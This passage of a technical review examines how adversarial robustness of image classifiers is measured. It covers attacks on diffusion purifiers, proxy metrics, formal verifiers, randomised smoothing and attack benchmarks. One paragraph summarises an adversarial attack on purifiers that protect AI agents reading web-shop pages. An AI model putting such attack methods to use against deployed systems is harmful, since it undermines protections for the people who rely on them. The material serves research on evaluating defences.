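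All of these figures came from one draw per image. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argued that this underestimates the risk from attackers who resubmit an image. They tested each of 512 CIFAR-10 images with ten draws. Under their attack, also called DiffHammer, DiffPure had an average accuracy of 42.5% and a worst-of-ten accuracy of 22.7%. For 46.3% of the images, the ten draws gave both right and wrong answers, so the result of a single draw on those images depended partly on chance.

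### DiffBreak

In *DiffBreak* (NeurIPS 2025), Kassis and colleagues argued that earlier evaluations used wrong gradients and too few draws. To get exact gradients, they used checkpointing, which saves only the partly denoised image at each step. The program then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time, so it never holds the whole calculation in memory.

Kassis and colleagues found errors in the code of several earlier attacks that had also used checkpointing. The most damaging was probably a rounding mismatch, which made the program recompute each step at a slightly different time value from the original. When they tested its effect on one image, the error grew as large as the correct gradient over the 100 steps that DiffPure uses.

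They tested on 256 images per dataset. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for DiffPure, with one earlier figure for comparison. The "smaller" and "larger" classifiers are two sizes of the same design, WideResNet-28-10 and WideResNet-70-16.

| Test | Classifier | Limit on the change | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw, earlier attack | Smaller | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 62.1% |
| One draw, corrected gradients | Smaller | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 48.1% |
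| 20 draws of the final image, all correct | Smaller | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 30.9% |
| 20 draws of the final image, all correct | Larger | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 35.2% |
| Worst of ten, at any step of the attack | Larger | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 17.2% |
| Majority of ten | Larger | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.5% |
| Majority of 128 | Larger | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 47.7% |
| Majority of 128, low-frequency attack | Larger | Perceptual distance | 3.1% |

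These rows do not form a single downward series. The first two come closest to showing the effect of better gradients, because they share a classifier, a budget and a way of counting. Even there, Kassis and colleagues averaged over 128 EOT samples, many more than usual, but ran only ten attack steps. The way of counting changes in the third row and again in each of the fifth, sixth and seventh. The fourth row changes the classifier, and the last changes the threat model.

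The 62.1% came from an evaluation by Yiming Liu and colleagues (a different group from the one behind AutoAE). Lee and Kim had already measured a lower figure, 46.8%. *ADBM* (2024) reported 45.8% using full gradients and many EOT samples, and Du and colleagues later measured 45.7% with a version of APGD. Four groups with different code put DiffPure's one-draw accuracy between about 46% and 48%. This agreement is good evidence that the original 70.6% was far too high. It also means that DiffBreak's much lower figures for DiffPure come mostly from counting differently, rather than from a stronger attack.

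The "worst of ten" figure can involve as many as 1,000 draws per image, because Kassis and colleagues tested ten draws at each of up to 100 attack steps and stopped at the first error. Suppose an image has a 1% chance of error per draw and the attack does nothing to raise it. Ten draws would produce an error 9.6% of the time, but 1,000 draws almost certainly would. The extra draws help an attacker who can query the real system at every step, but not one who prepares the image on a private copy, because the real system will use fresh random numbers when the image arrives.

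The low-frequency attack changes neighbouring pixels together, which produces smooth distortions that random noise does not easily hide. It limits the change with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look to people, instead of an ℓp norm. Its 3.1% result is best compared with the 47.7% in the row above, since both tests use a majority of 128 draws. The drop is serious for anyone who wants DiffPure to stop changes that people wouldn't notice. It doesn't refute a claim of robustness at 8/255 in ℓ∞, because the altered images can lie outside that budget.

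DiffBreak's clearest case of wrong gradients is MimicDiffusion, a purifier whose designers had reported 92.7% robust accuracy with the smaller classifier. It generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide at each step. That guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives to compute how the input affects the result. Standard software leaves these out by default, so the original evaluation had no useful gradient to follow. When Kassis and colleagues included them, accuracy fell to 2.7% in the worst of 128 draws and 25.8% by majority vote. Strict counting can't explain the second figure, because an attack had to change the majority vote to succeed.

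### Does purification need a special attack?

Wang and colleagues designed DiffHammer because they thought EOT itself was flawed. Suppose half of the draws fail only if a pixel gets brighter and the other half only if it gets darker. The two sets of gradients cancel out, so an attack that averages them leaves the pixel unchanged. An attack that ignored one half would succeed in 50% of draws. They call this conflict the "gradient dilemma" and proved that averaging does worse than targeting one group when the best changes for the two groups are far enough apart.

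DiffHammer alternates between estimating how likely each draw is to share a weakness with the others and averaging the gradients, with more weight on the draws that are more likely to share one. To save time, it combines the gradients at the purifier's output and sends the result back through only one representative draw. In the original tests, it reduced DiffPure's worst-of-ten accuracy to 22.7%, compared with 31.1% for PGD with ordinary EOT.

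Kassis and colleagues reply that the ordinary attack lost because of a bug. They inspected DiffHammer's code and report that it ran the purifier with small steps but computed gradients as if the steps had been large. They also argue that special attacks are unnecessary, citing their theorem that ordinary averaging with exact gradients estimates the correct direction for raising the probability of error, and that following that direction changes what the diffusion model generates. They then ran all three attacks with corrected gradients. GDMP is a purifier like DiffPure that also uses the original input to guide the denoising.

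| Attack | DiffPure, worst of ten | DiffPure, majority of ten | GDMP, worst of ten | GDMP, majority of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack with EOT | 17.2% | 39.5% | 7.0% | 16.8% |
| DiffAttack | 15.6% | 39.5% | 3.9% | 14.5% |
| DiffHammer | 10.2% | 38.3% | 7.8% | 25.4% |

On the majority measure, the results support Kassis and colleagues. DiffHammer's advantage on DiffPure is only three images out of 256, and on GDMP it does clearly worse than the ordinary attack. DiffAttack has a small lead on GDMP, but on an ImageNet model protected by DiffPure it leaves 42.2% accuracy, while the ordinary attack leaves 32.8%.

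The worst-of-ten results for DiffPure are less favourable to Kassis and colleagues, because DiffHammer still leads PGD by 7 percentage points, or 18 images. They attribute such differences to random variation, but equally strong attacks would seldom differ this much by chance. The original gap was 8.4 points, so correcting the gradients hardly reduced it. (DiffBreak's table lists the original PGD figures for DiffPure and GDMP the wrong way round, which makes the original gap look larger.) On GDMP, the correction did remove DiffHammer's lead.

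The two theoretical arguments are compatible. Following the exact gradient of the average loss can still lead to a compromise that fools neither group of draws. Concentrating on one vulnerable group is a sensible way to cause a single error, but it may not fool a majority of draws. The measurements for DiffPure fit this, though they come from one defence and a small set of images. An evaluator who reports a majority can reasonably start with the ordinary attack, and one who reports the worst of N has good reason to run DiffHammer as well.

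### The defenders' case

Defenders can fairly object that worst-of-N counting penalises any randomised system, even when nobody attacks it. In Wang and colleagues' own results, DiffPure had an average accuracy of 91.0% on unaltered images but a worst-of-ten accuracy of 76.6%, a drop of more than 14 points without an attack. If the errors had been spread evenly over the images, worst-of-ten accuracy would have been about 39%, so most of the errors fell on a minority of difficult images. Kassis and colleagues compare their 17.2% with an accuracy of 89.1% on unaltered images, which they measured with one draw. A baseline measured with ten draws would make the attack's effect look smaller.

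This objection is weaker for systems that allow repeated attempts, where the extra errors are a real weakness. It is strongest against counting errors at every attack step. Du and colleagues argue that an evaluator should save the final altered images and score them afterwards with fresh draws. When they did this for DiffAttack, DiffPure's accuracy was 55.5% with one draw and 61.6% with 50, compared with 46.9% in the original paper. They attribute the difference to stopping at the first error, which selects images that were misclassified by chance.

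Du and colleagues also propose treating a randomised defence as a deterministic classifier whose output is the average over infinitely many draws. They approximate this average with 50 draws. Averaging makes results more repeatable. In three repeated attacks on the same 60 images, accuracy was 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3% with one draw, and 55.0%, 56.7% and 58.3% with 50.

Majority voting recovers much of what a defence loses under worst-of-N counting. In Kassis and colleagues' tests, it raised DiffPure's score from 17.2% to 39.5% with ten draws, and to 47.7% with 128. On an A100, a large graphics processor, purifying an image took 5.3 seconds for one draw, 6.5 seconds for ten and 26.5 seconds for 128, so a vote of ten is practical wherever a single draw is.

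It is less clear whether voting improves on a single draw. Kassis and colleagues report 35.2% for one draw, but they again counted an error at any step of the attack. Du and colleagues scored the same saved images with one draw and with an average over 50. Averaging lowered accuracy from 45.7% to 42.8% at 8/255 in ℓ∞, but raised it from 70.0% to 77.6% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, where the attack was weaker. This matches the worked example, where voting helps only on images that the model gets right more often than not.

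Adding purification to a classifier that is already robust can make it less robust. Wang and colleagues put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained model with a robust accuracy of 60.0%, and average accuracy under the strongest attack fell to 51.8%. The counting method can't explain this drop, because average accuracy doesn't penalise randomness.

### Newer purifiers and tests

Some designers have responded by changing the purifier. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) replace the fixed denoising process with an optimisation that adjusts the image to fit the diffusion model's estimates at several noise levels. They tested it against several adaptive attacks, including DiffBreak's, and report that it resisted ℓ∞ attacks better than earlier purifiers. It had more difficulty removing ℓ2-bounded changes. Robust accuracy rose further when they combined it with their earlier method, AAOpt,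 which learns from examples what adversarial changes look like.

The designers produced these results themselves, and the new purifier runs an optimisation loop that an attacker has to differentiate through. MimicDiffusion's 92.7% came from not doing this properly. Wesego and Rooshenas warn that incorrect differentiation can make such purifiers look far too robust, and they kept the higher-order gradients in their own attacks. An independent attack would still be much stronger evidence.

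*NADD* (2026) adds more noise than earlier purifiers but removes it in far fewer steps, so an evaluator can compute full gradients without special techniques. For longer processes, full gradients still require a lot of computation, even with checkpointing. Du and colleagues needed nine days for each experiment on DiffPure, using graphics processors with 12 gigabytes of memory.

Some evaluators still use the older shortcuts because full gradients take too much computation. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tests a purifier for sound recordings with BPDA and EOT for this reason. The results need checking with a stronger attack, because BPDA overstated DiffPure's accuracy by 37 points in Du and colleagues' tests, though audio purifiers may behave differently from image purifiers such as DiffPure.

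*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) describes a more careful test of purifiers that protect AI agents reading web-shop pages. The attack used exact gradients averaged over noise draws. Scoring the altered pages again with 32 fresh draws changed the main results by no more than 2.6 points, so lucky draws had little influence. Running the attack for longer on 20 pages lowered accuracy by 2.5 points for one purifier and 15 points for another, so the original attack on the second had not converged. In a further check on ten pages, the perturbation limit was raised to 128/255, enough to turn any page a uniform grey, yet accuracy with the two purifiers was still 30% and 35%. Unless guessing would do about as well, the attack was still missing changes that would have worked.

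## Scores and guarantees computed without an attack

Most of the results so far depend on how well somebody searched for adversarial examples. Certificates and proxy metrics both avoid this search, but only certificates prove a bound on robust accuracy. A proxy metric is a score that evaluators compute from a model's internal features or gradients and hope will correlate with robustness. Because it doesn't bound robust accuracy, they have to check it against a method that does.

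### The Robustness Difference Index

Before an image classifier picks a label, it converts the image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Images that the model puts in the same class tend to have similar feature vectors, so they form a cluster. In *RDI*, Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025) proposed judging robustness by how tight these clusters are and how far apart they lie. They reason that an image in a tight cluster far from the others is also far from the decision boundary, where the model's label changes, so an attacker has to alter the image more to change its label.

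Their Robustness Difference Index (RDI) needs only unaltered images. The evaluator groups the images by the label the model gives them and averages the feature vectors in each group to find its centre, cₖ. The average of all the centres is c₀. Then

IntraD = the mean distance from a class's feature vectors to its own centre cₖ, averaged over the classes

InterD = the distance ‖cₖ − c₀‖₂, averaged over the classes

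RDI = (InterD − IntraD) / max(InterD, IntraD).

The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher score is supposed to mean a more robust model. Suppose each feature vector is a single number, with values of 1 and 3 for the images in class A and 8 and 12 for those in class B. The class centres are 2 and 10. Class A's features are on average 1 away from their centre and class B's are 2 away, so IntraD is 1.5. Both centres are 4 away from their average, 6, so InterD is 4. RDI is (4 − 1.5)/4, or 0.625.

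RDI revises *ROBY* (2020), an earlier metric built on the same idea. ROBY adds the within-class distances of two classes, subtracts the distance between their centres and averages the result over every pair of classes, which means 45 pairs for 10 classes and 19,900 for 200. ROBY also rescales the distances separately for each model, and Song and colleagues say this is why it compares models poorly. On MNIST, ROBY ranked one network the least robust of six, although that network had the second-highest accuracy under attack.

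Song and colleagues tested RDI on six networks for each of four image datasets, seven networks for Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), and five speech-recognition models. On all six datasets, RDI ranked the models in the same order as their accuracy under attack did. RDI took an average of 4.4 seconds on the six networks common to all the image datasets, while a PGD attack took 133 seconds.

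### The attacks behind the validation

Agreement with an attack is good evidence for a proxy metric only if the attack measures robustness well. On CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues set the ℓ∞ budget at 0.1, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, but ran PGD for only ten steps of 0.0025. The attack could therefore move each pixel at most 0.025 from its starting point, a quarter of the budget.

Song and colleagues do not say whether PGD started from the original image or from a random point inside the budget. If it started from the original image, they effectively tested a budget of 0.025. A random start would allow larger changes, but mostly in directions that do not help the attack. In a linear model, the random part raises the score about as often as it lowers it, and the ten steps still do only about a quarter of the damage the full budget allows.

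PGD also appears to have been weak here. Square Attack, which does not use gradients, succeeded more often than PGD on all 18 networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which is one of the five warning signs from 2018. On CIFAR-10, PGD left the networks with between 9% and 27% accuracy, although they apparently had no defence. An undefended network from Mądry's group kept only 3.5% accuracy under PGD at less than a third of the budget. A strong attack would probably have reduced all six CIFAR-10 networks to almost zero, so there would have been no ranking for RDI to match.

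The matching orders therefore show that RDI tracks how well ordinary models withstand weak attacks, which may be a different property from robustness. On CIFAR-100, ranking the six networks by accuracy on unaltered images also gave the same order, so RDI added no information. It did add information on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where ranking by accuracy on unaltered images gave quite a different order.

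Song and colleagues also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained versions, and RDI was higher for almost all of the trained ones. This comparison is more relevant, but telling a defended model from an undefended one is much easier than ranking two defended models. Talluri attempted the harder task with ten RobustBench models and reports rankings close to AutoAttack's, but used a different formula. It measures the distance between pairs of class centres instead of the distance from each centre to their average. This would raise the score in the two-class example from 0.625 to 0.81, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. The original study included a vision transformer and two speech transformers, although Talluri criticises it for testing only convolutional networks.

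### Separation without robustness

RDI measures distances between features, while an attacker's budget limits changes to the input. The distances between features can grow or shrink even if the model's decision boundary stays the same.

In the two-class example, suppose the feature is the input value, and the model answers B for anything above 6. To change the label, an attacker has to shift an input of 3 by 3 units, and an input of 8 by 2 units. Now add a step that replaces each feature z with tanh(z − 6), a smooth function that flattens out at −1 for low values and at 1 for high ones. Class A's features become −0.9999 and −0.995, and class B's become 0.964 and 0.99999. If the model now answers B for anything above 0, it gives every input the same label as before, so its robustness is unchanged. But the clusters are now very tight, and RDI has risen from 0.625 to 0.99.

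Training can have a similar effect. Pulling features towards well-separated target points should produce a high RDI, but a defence that did this kept less than 0.5% accuracy when Tramèr and colleagues attacked it. Song and colleagues suggest adding RDI to training as an alternative to adversarial training. But a high RDI is much weaker evidence of robustness once designers train for it, because tightening the clusters is easier than moving the decision boundary away from the inputs.

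Cluster distances have also predicted robustness to image corruptions poorly. Unlike adversarial perturbations, these corruptions are not chosen by an attacker. *Estimating the Robustness of Classification Models* (2021) compared a simple score of this type with 12 models' resistance to corruptions and found that it explained at most 29% of the variation between models.

### CLEVER and the missing gradients

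CLEVER comes closer to a certificate, because it starts from a valid proof and estimates one number in it. The proof concerns the margin g(x) = f_c(x) − f_t(x), the gap between the scores of the predicted class c and another class t. Suppose the size of the margin's gradient never exceeds L within a distance R of the input x₀. A change of size r can then reduce the margin by at most L × r, so class t cannot overtake class c until r reaches

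min( g(x₀) / L, R ).

For ℓ∞ changes, the gradient's size is measured by its ℓ1 norm. The linear classifier f(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ has the same gradient everywhere, with ℓ1 norm 4, so at the input (0.5, 0.3) the formula gives 1.2/4 = 0.3, the exact distance found earlier.

A neural network's gradient varies from point to point, and L depends on the steepest point in the region. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced CLEVER, estimates L by sampling. The evaluator draws batches of random points near the image, records the largest gradient in each batch, and uses a statistical model of extreme values to estimate the upper limit from these maxima. For one ImageNet network, the paper used 200 batches of 1,024 points, or 204,800 gradients for each image and target class.

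Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample adds a rounding step in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network. Rounding makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero, the estimate of L is zero, and the score rises to its maximum, R.

Strictly, CLEVER's theory doesn't cover rounding, because rounding makes the output jump, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a very steep ramp. If the ramps took up one trillionth of each pixel's range, then for an image with 3,072 values, 204,800 random samples would have less than a 0.1% chance of landing on any ramp. But the true L would be enormous, and a correct bound would be close to zero. Numerical rounding inside a computer can have the same effect, and CLEVER's output doesn't show when this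 happens.

CLEVER's designers replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) that the score is meant for people who know how their model works. Someone who knows about the rounding can use BPDA, which ignores the rounding step when computing gradients. They tested this on 100 ImageNet images, with the closest wrong class as the target. The average score was 0.142 for the original network, 0.102 with pixel rounding and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so neither transformation inflated the score.

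The reply covers only masking that the evaluator recognises, and Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates in that case. Masking can also go unnoticed, so an evaluator who uses CLEVER has to study the defence just as an adaptive attacker would. An attack can prove a CLEVER score too high by succeeding with a change smaller than the score. On the original ImageNet network, a strong attack needed an average change of 0.206, which is consistent with the score of 0.142 but doesn't confirm it.

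### Proving a bound

A certificate based on this kind of argument requires a bound that holds at every point in the allowed region, including points nobody sampled. Bound propagation computes one by passing ranges of values, instead of single values, through the network layer by layer.

Suppose a network has one input x, which starts at 0 and which the attacker may move by up to 1 in either direction. It has two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and its score is 1.5 − h₁ − h₂. The label is correct as long as the score is positive. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so the calculation gives a lowest possible score of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. The proof fails even though the network is robust. The two units can never both be 1, because one is zero whenever the other is positive, but the calculation treats their ranges as independent.

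Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If x is zero or more, h₂ is 0, and if x is zero or less, h₁ is 0. The score is at least 0.5 in both cases, so the input now has a certificate. This method is called branch and bound. Verifiers, the programs that search for such proofs, also use tighter bounds that track how each unit depends on the input. Computing time grows quickly because each uncertain unit can double the number of cases, and 50 of them could produce about 10¹⁵ cases.

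Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools combine bound propagation with branch and bound. The winner was α,β-CROWN. The competition also included problems from six networks trained to be easy to certify. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN had spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network:

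| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Accuracy, unaltered images | Certified | Undecided | Range for true robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
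| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

The last column follows from the others if the verifier found an actual error on every image that it neither certified nor left undecided. On that assumption, the first network has 6,604 certified images, 658 undecided ones and 2,738 with errors, including 1,646 that it misclassified without any alteration. The gap between the lower and upper bounds is the 658 undecided images, since any of them could be robust or vulnerable.

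At 2/255, the standard CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide one's. Either network could still be more robust, because the wide network's range of possible robust accuracy contains the standard network's entire range. The difference in certified accuracy may only mean that the standard network is easier to verify.

At 8/255, the ranges are less than two points wide, but the accuracies are low. The leading RobustBench model at the same budget has 73.71% accuracy under attack, about twice the certified accuracy here, but the two figures come from different models. Training a network for certification makes tight proofs possible but greatly lowers accuracy, and 57% on unaltered images is low for CIFAR-10. Much of the RobustBench model's advantage is probably real, but no proof in this comparison guarantees any of it.

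Results also depend on the verifier. The competition used 60 test problems from these six networks, and the selection deliberately included many hard problems. α,β-CROWN proved robustness in 27 of them, while PyRAT, which came third overall in the main track, proved it in only 6. If an input has no certificate, a better verifier or more time may therefore be enough to certify it, without any change to the defence.

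Network size also limits verifiers. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers and are tested at a budget of 1/255. Verifiers can handle some much larger networks, including one for ImageNet with 138 million parameters. The problems for that network allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to every pixel, so solving one does not necessarily provide much evidence of robustness to an ordinary ℓ∞ attack.

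### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image, usually made with Gaussian noise, and takes a vote. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change the vote by much. The certificate applies to this vote, not to the original classifier. Because the method doesn't analyse the network's layers, it works with a classifier of any size.

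Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, turned this into a formula. (They are a different group from the one that studied TRADES.) Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the two most common answers. Their proof uses the Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, which depends on a parameter α greater than 1. Moving the image by an ℓ2 distance r creates a divergence of αr²/(2σ²) between the old and new clouds, and classifying the copies cannot increase it. To change the winner of the vote, the divergence between the two sets of answers has to be at least

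D(α) = −log( 1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2M ), where M = [ (p₁^(1−α) + p₂^(1−α)) / 2 ]^(1/(1−α)).

The vote is therefore safe against any ℓ2 change smaller than

r = σ · √( 2D(α)/α ),

and the evaluator may use whichever α gives the largest r.

If σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, then α = 1.5, which is close to the best choice, gives M = 0.225 and D = −log 0.45, or about 0.80. The certified radius is 0.25 × √(1.6/1.5), or about 0.26. The same approach certifies robustness to ℓ1 changes when used with a different kind of noise.

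Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the sharper ℓ2 radius now in common use in 2019. If the top answer has probability p, which must be more than one half, the radius is

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p. To see where this comes from, imagine a flat decision boundary at distance d from the image. Noise leaves a copy on the correct side with probability Φ(d/σ), so a classifier that is right with probability p has its boundary at d = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, implies that a flat boundary is the worst case for a given p, so the radius is safe for every other shape too. In the example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.32, about a quarter larger than 0.26.

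Nobody knows p exactly, so the evaluator has to estimate it from a finite number of noisy copies and use a cautious lower limit. This restricts the radius even if the classifier never makes a mistake. With n correct answers out of n, the lower limit on p at 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/n):

| Noisy copies, all classified correctly | Lower limit on p | Certified ℓ2 radius with σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
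| 100 | 0.9705 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.9970 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 0.9997 | 0.86 |
| 100,000 | 0.99997 | 1.00 |

A hundred noisy copies of an image are not quite enough to certify RobustBench's ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and each further factor of ten adds less to the radius. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is much harder to certify, because changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by that amount produces an ℓ2 change of 8/255 × √3,072, or 1.74. To certify that radius with σ = 0.25, an evaluator would need about 1.7 trillion noisy copies of each image, all classified correctly.

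Adding more noise lowers the p needed for a given radius. With σ = 1, a radius of 1.74 requires p to be only about 0.96, but the noise then has a standard deviation as large as the full range of a pixel, and few classifiers would still recognise the picture. Li and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which a larger σ increases the radius for given probabilities but brings the top two probabilities closer together.

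These certificates are also statistical. At 95% confidence, the lower limit on p can be too high in up to 5% of cases, and the certificate may then be wrong. Li and colleagues allow for this by multiplying their certified accuracy by 0.95. A verifier that uses bound propagation does not have this source of error, but it depends on its code being correct.

### Errors in the verifiers

A false certificate is hard to notice because, when a verifier reports a proof and no other tool can find an error, there is usually no correct answer to compare it with. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) solved this in *SoundnessBench* by training networks to have known adversarial examples. They wanted attacks to miss these examples, so that verifiers would have to attempt a proof, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues had planted examples that a good attack should find.

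Their training has two conflicting aims. For each chosen input, they train the network to misclassify, by a small margin, a random point near the edge of the budget. They also use adversarial training to make the network classify the rest of the region correctly. Because correcting one error tends to bring back another, each update also includes the altered inputs from up to 300 recent passes through the training data. Afterwards, they keep only the examples on which both AutoAttack and a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps fail.

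This produced 206 hidden adversarial examples in 26 small networks. In two of the networks, with perturbation budgets of 0.2 and 0.5, Zhou and colleagues measured how far these examples were from a correctly classified point, and the distance averaged less than 0.001. An attack-based evaluation would have counted all 206 inputs as robust, although such cases may be rare in ordinary networks.

Three established verifiers wrongly reported some of these vulnerable inputs as robust. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each did so for 10 of them in one of its two modes. Both used the same software library, which wrongly assumed that the windows in an average-pooling layer never overlap or leave gaps. Because the two tools shared this error, their agreement on these networks gave no further evidence that the inputs were robust. The library's developers fixed the error after receiving the test cases.

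The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs, 19 of them on vision transformers. Its developers suspect a problem with an external solver, but nobody has established the cause. In the 2023 competition, Marabou had reported verifying every problem in a vision transformer benchmark, and the organisers later found those results unsound. The tests found no false proofs from PyRAT or from the 2024 version of Marabou, but neither could run the vision transformers.

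The verification competition has since adopted SoundnessBench. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every problem in that year's version had a counterexample, so a tool could avoid errors by never claiming a proof. The 2026 version also includes problems with valid proofs. On its 60 problems, Ladner and colleagues recorded one penalty for α,β-CROWN and eight for NeuralSAT. A tool also receives a penalty if it reports an error without a valid counterexample, so these penalties do not necessarily indicate false proofs.

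A correct proof about a network may not hold exactly for the program that runs it. Most verifiers model the network with exact real-number arithmetic, while a computer rounds each step, so the label of an input very close to the boundary can depend on the software. The 2026 competition therefore runs every counterexample in one fixed software environment. It accepts counterexamples whose outputs miss the required condition by up to 0.0001, but does not use them to overrule another tool's proof.

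As a stronger safeguard, Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require each verifier to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check, so that readers don't have to trust the verifier. Some verifiers can already output such proofs.

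## The size and type of perturbation tested

An attack result or a certificate holds for one perturbation budget in one norm. Changing the budget or the norm can change how models rank, even if the attacks are as strong as possible.

### Robustness as a curve

The robustness–perturbation curve plots robust accuracy against ε. It starts at the accuracy on unaltered images and cannot rise as ε grows, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does.

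Suppose two models classify the same five images. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ change to each image, in units of 1/255, that makes each model misclassify it. A zero means the model misclassifies the unaltered image.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Model B | 3 | 5 | 7 | 14 | 20 |

At a budget of 2/255, A has a robust accuracy of 80% and B has 100%. At 8/255, A still has 80% but B has 40%. At 12/255, A has 0% and B has 40%. Their accuracy curves cross twice, but a leaderboard that tests only at 8/255 would just show A with twice the robust accuracy of B.

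An evaluator can measure the curve of robust accuracy against ε by running a fixed-budget attack such as PGD at many values of ε. A minimum-norm attack, such as AutoAttack's FAB, is more direct. It searches for the smallest change that causes an error on each image, so one run gives an estimate for every ε. The change it finds may be larger than the smallest one that exists, so the measured curve is an upper bound on the true curve.

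The curve, too, can be reduced to one number in more than one way. The area under it equals the average distance in the table, which is 8 for A and 9.8 for B. *ROBIC* (Maho, Bonnet and colleagues, 2021) instead proposed the half-distortion, the size of change that halves a model's original accuracy. The half-distortion is 10 for A and 7 for B, so the two summaries rank the models in opposite orders.

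Maho's group found that accuracy fell roughly exponentially with perturbation size on the ImageNet models they tested, so the starting accuracy and the half-distortion (the perturbation size that halves accuracy) describe most of the curve. An ordinary ResNet-50 started at 77.9% and had a white-box half-distortion of 0.10, measured as the typical change per pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255. An adversarially trained version started at 60.8% and had a half-distortion of 2.56. If both curves are exponential, they cross at a change of about 0.04, and the ordinary network is more accurate only below that size.

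### Measuring how close an attack comes to the best known result

A minimum-norm attack does not reveal how much smaller the changes could have been. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, addressed this by running a large pool of attacks and keeping the smallest successful change that any of them found for each image. The curve from these changes is the attack frontier. They then scored each attack by how close its own curve came to the frontier, a score that Scionis and colleagues call the Attack Optimality Index:

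AOI = (ρ(0) · ε_min − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ(0) · ε_min − area under the frontier).

Here ρ(0) is the accuracy on unaltered images, and ε_min is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. Both areas stop at ε_min.

Suppose a model classifies three images correctly. One attack fools it with changes of size 4, 6 and 10, and another with changes of size 5, 5 and 8. The frontier uses the smaller change for each image, which gives 4, 5 and 8. The largest of these is ε_min, so ε_min is 8, and the area under the frontier is their mean, 17/3, or about 5.67. The first attack's 10 counts as 8 because the calculation stops at ε_min, so both attacks have an area of 6. Each attack therefore has an index of (8 − 6)/(8 − 5.67), or about 0.86. Together they score 1.

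Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, and none reached 100% on average over the models. Different code for the same attack produced very different results. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ1, the original code for APGD scored 90.9%, but the ART library's version scored about 26%. ART restarted the attack five times by default and used up its computing allowance before it tried smaller perturbation budgets. On ImageNet in ℓ∞, the original code scored 39.1%, while another library's version scored 97%, apparently because it used the DLR loss by default instead of cross-entropy.

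Scionis and colleagues used the index to build ensembles of minimum-norm attacks. They collected 30 models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, and tested each on 1,000 images under the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. They chose from seven search methods, all with versions that target particular wrong classes and most with optional restarts. One was a new form of APGD that shrinks its perturbation budget after each success and expands it after each failure.

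They measured computation in queries, where one query is a forward or backward pass through the model. Their program starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack would raise the average index most per added query. This resembles AutoAE's greedy method, but AutoAE optimises for a single budget. They ran the program on 17 of the models to build ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, then tested the ensembles on the other 13. The average index on those 13 was within 0.4 percentage points of the average on the 17.

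The table compares AutoAttack with the largest ensemble on all 30 models. AutoAttack has no standard version for ℓ0.

| Norm | AutoAttack's index | Ensemble's index | Models on which the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack at the standard budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 93.61–99.32% | 98.31–99.42% | 20 of 30 |
| ℓ2 | 93.67–99.99% | 98.42–99.95% | 29 of 30 |
| ℓ∞ | 98.29–99.87% | 99.12–99.87% | 13 of 30 |

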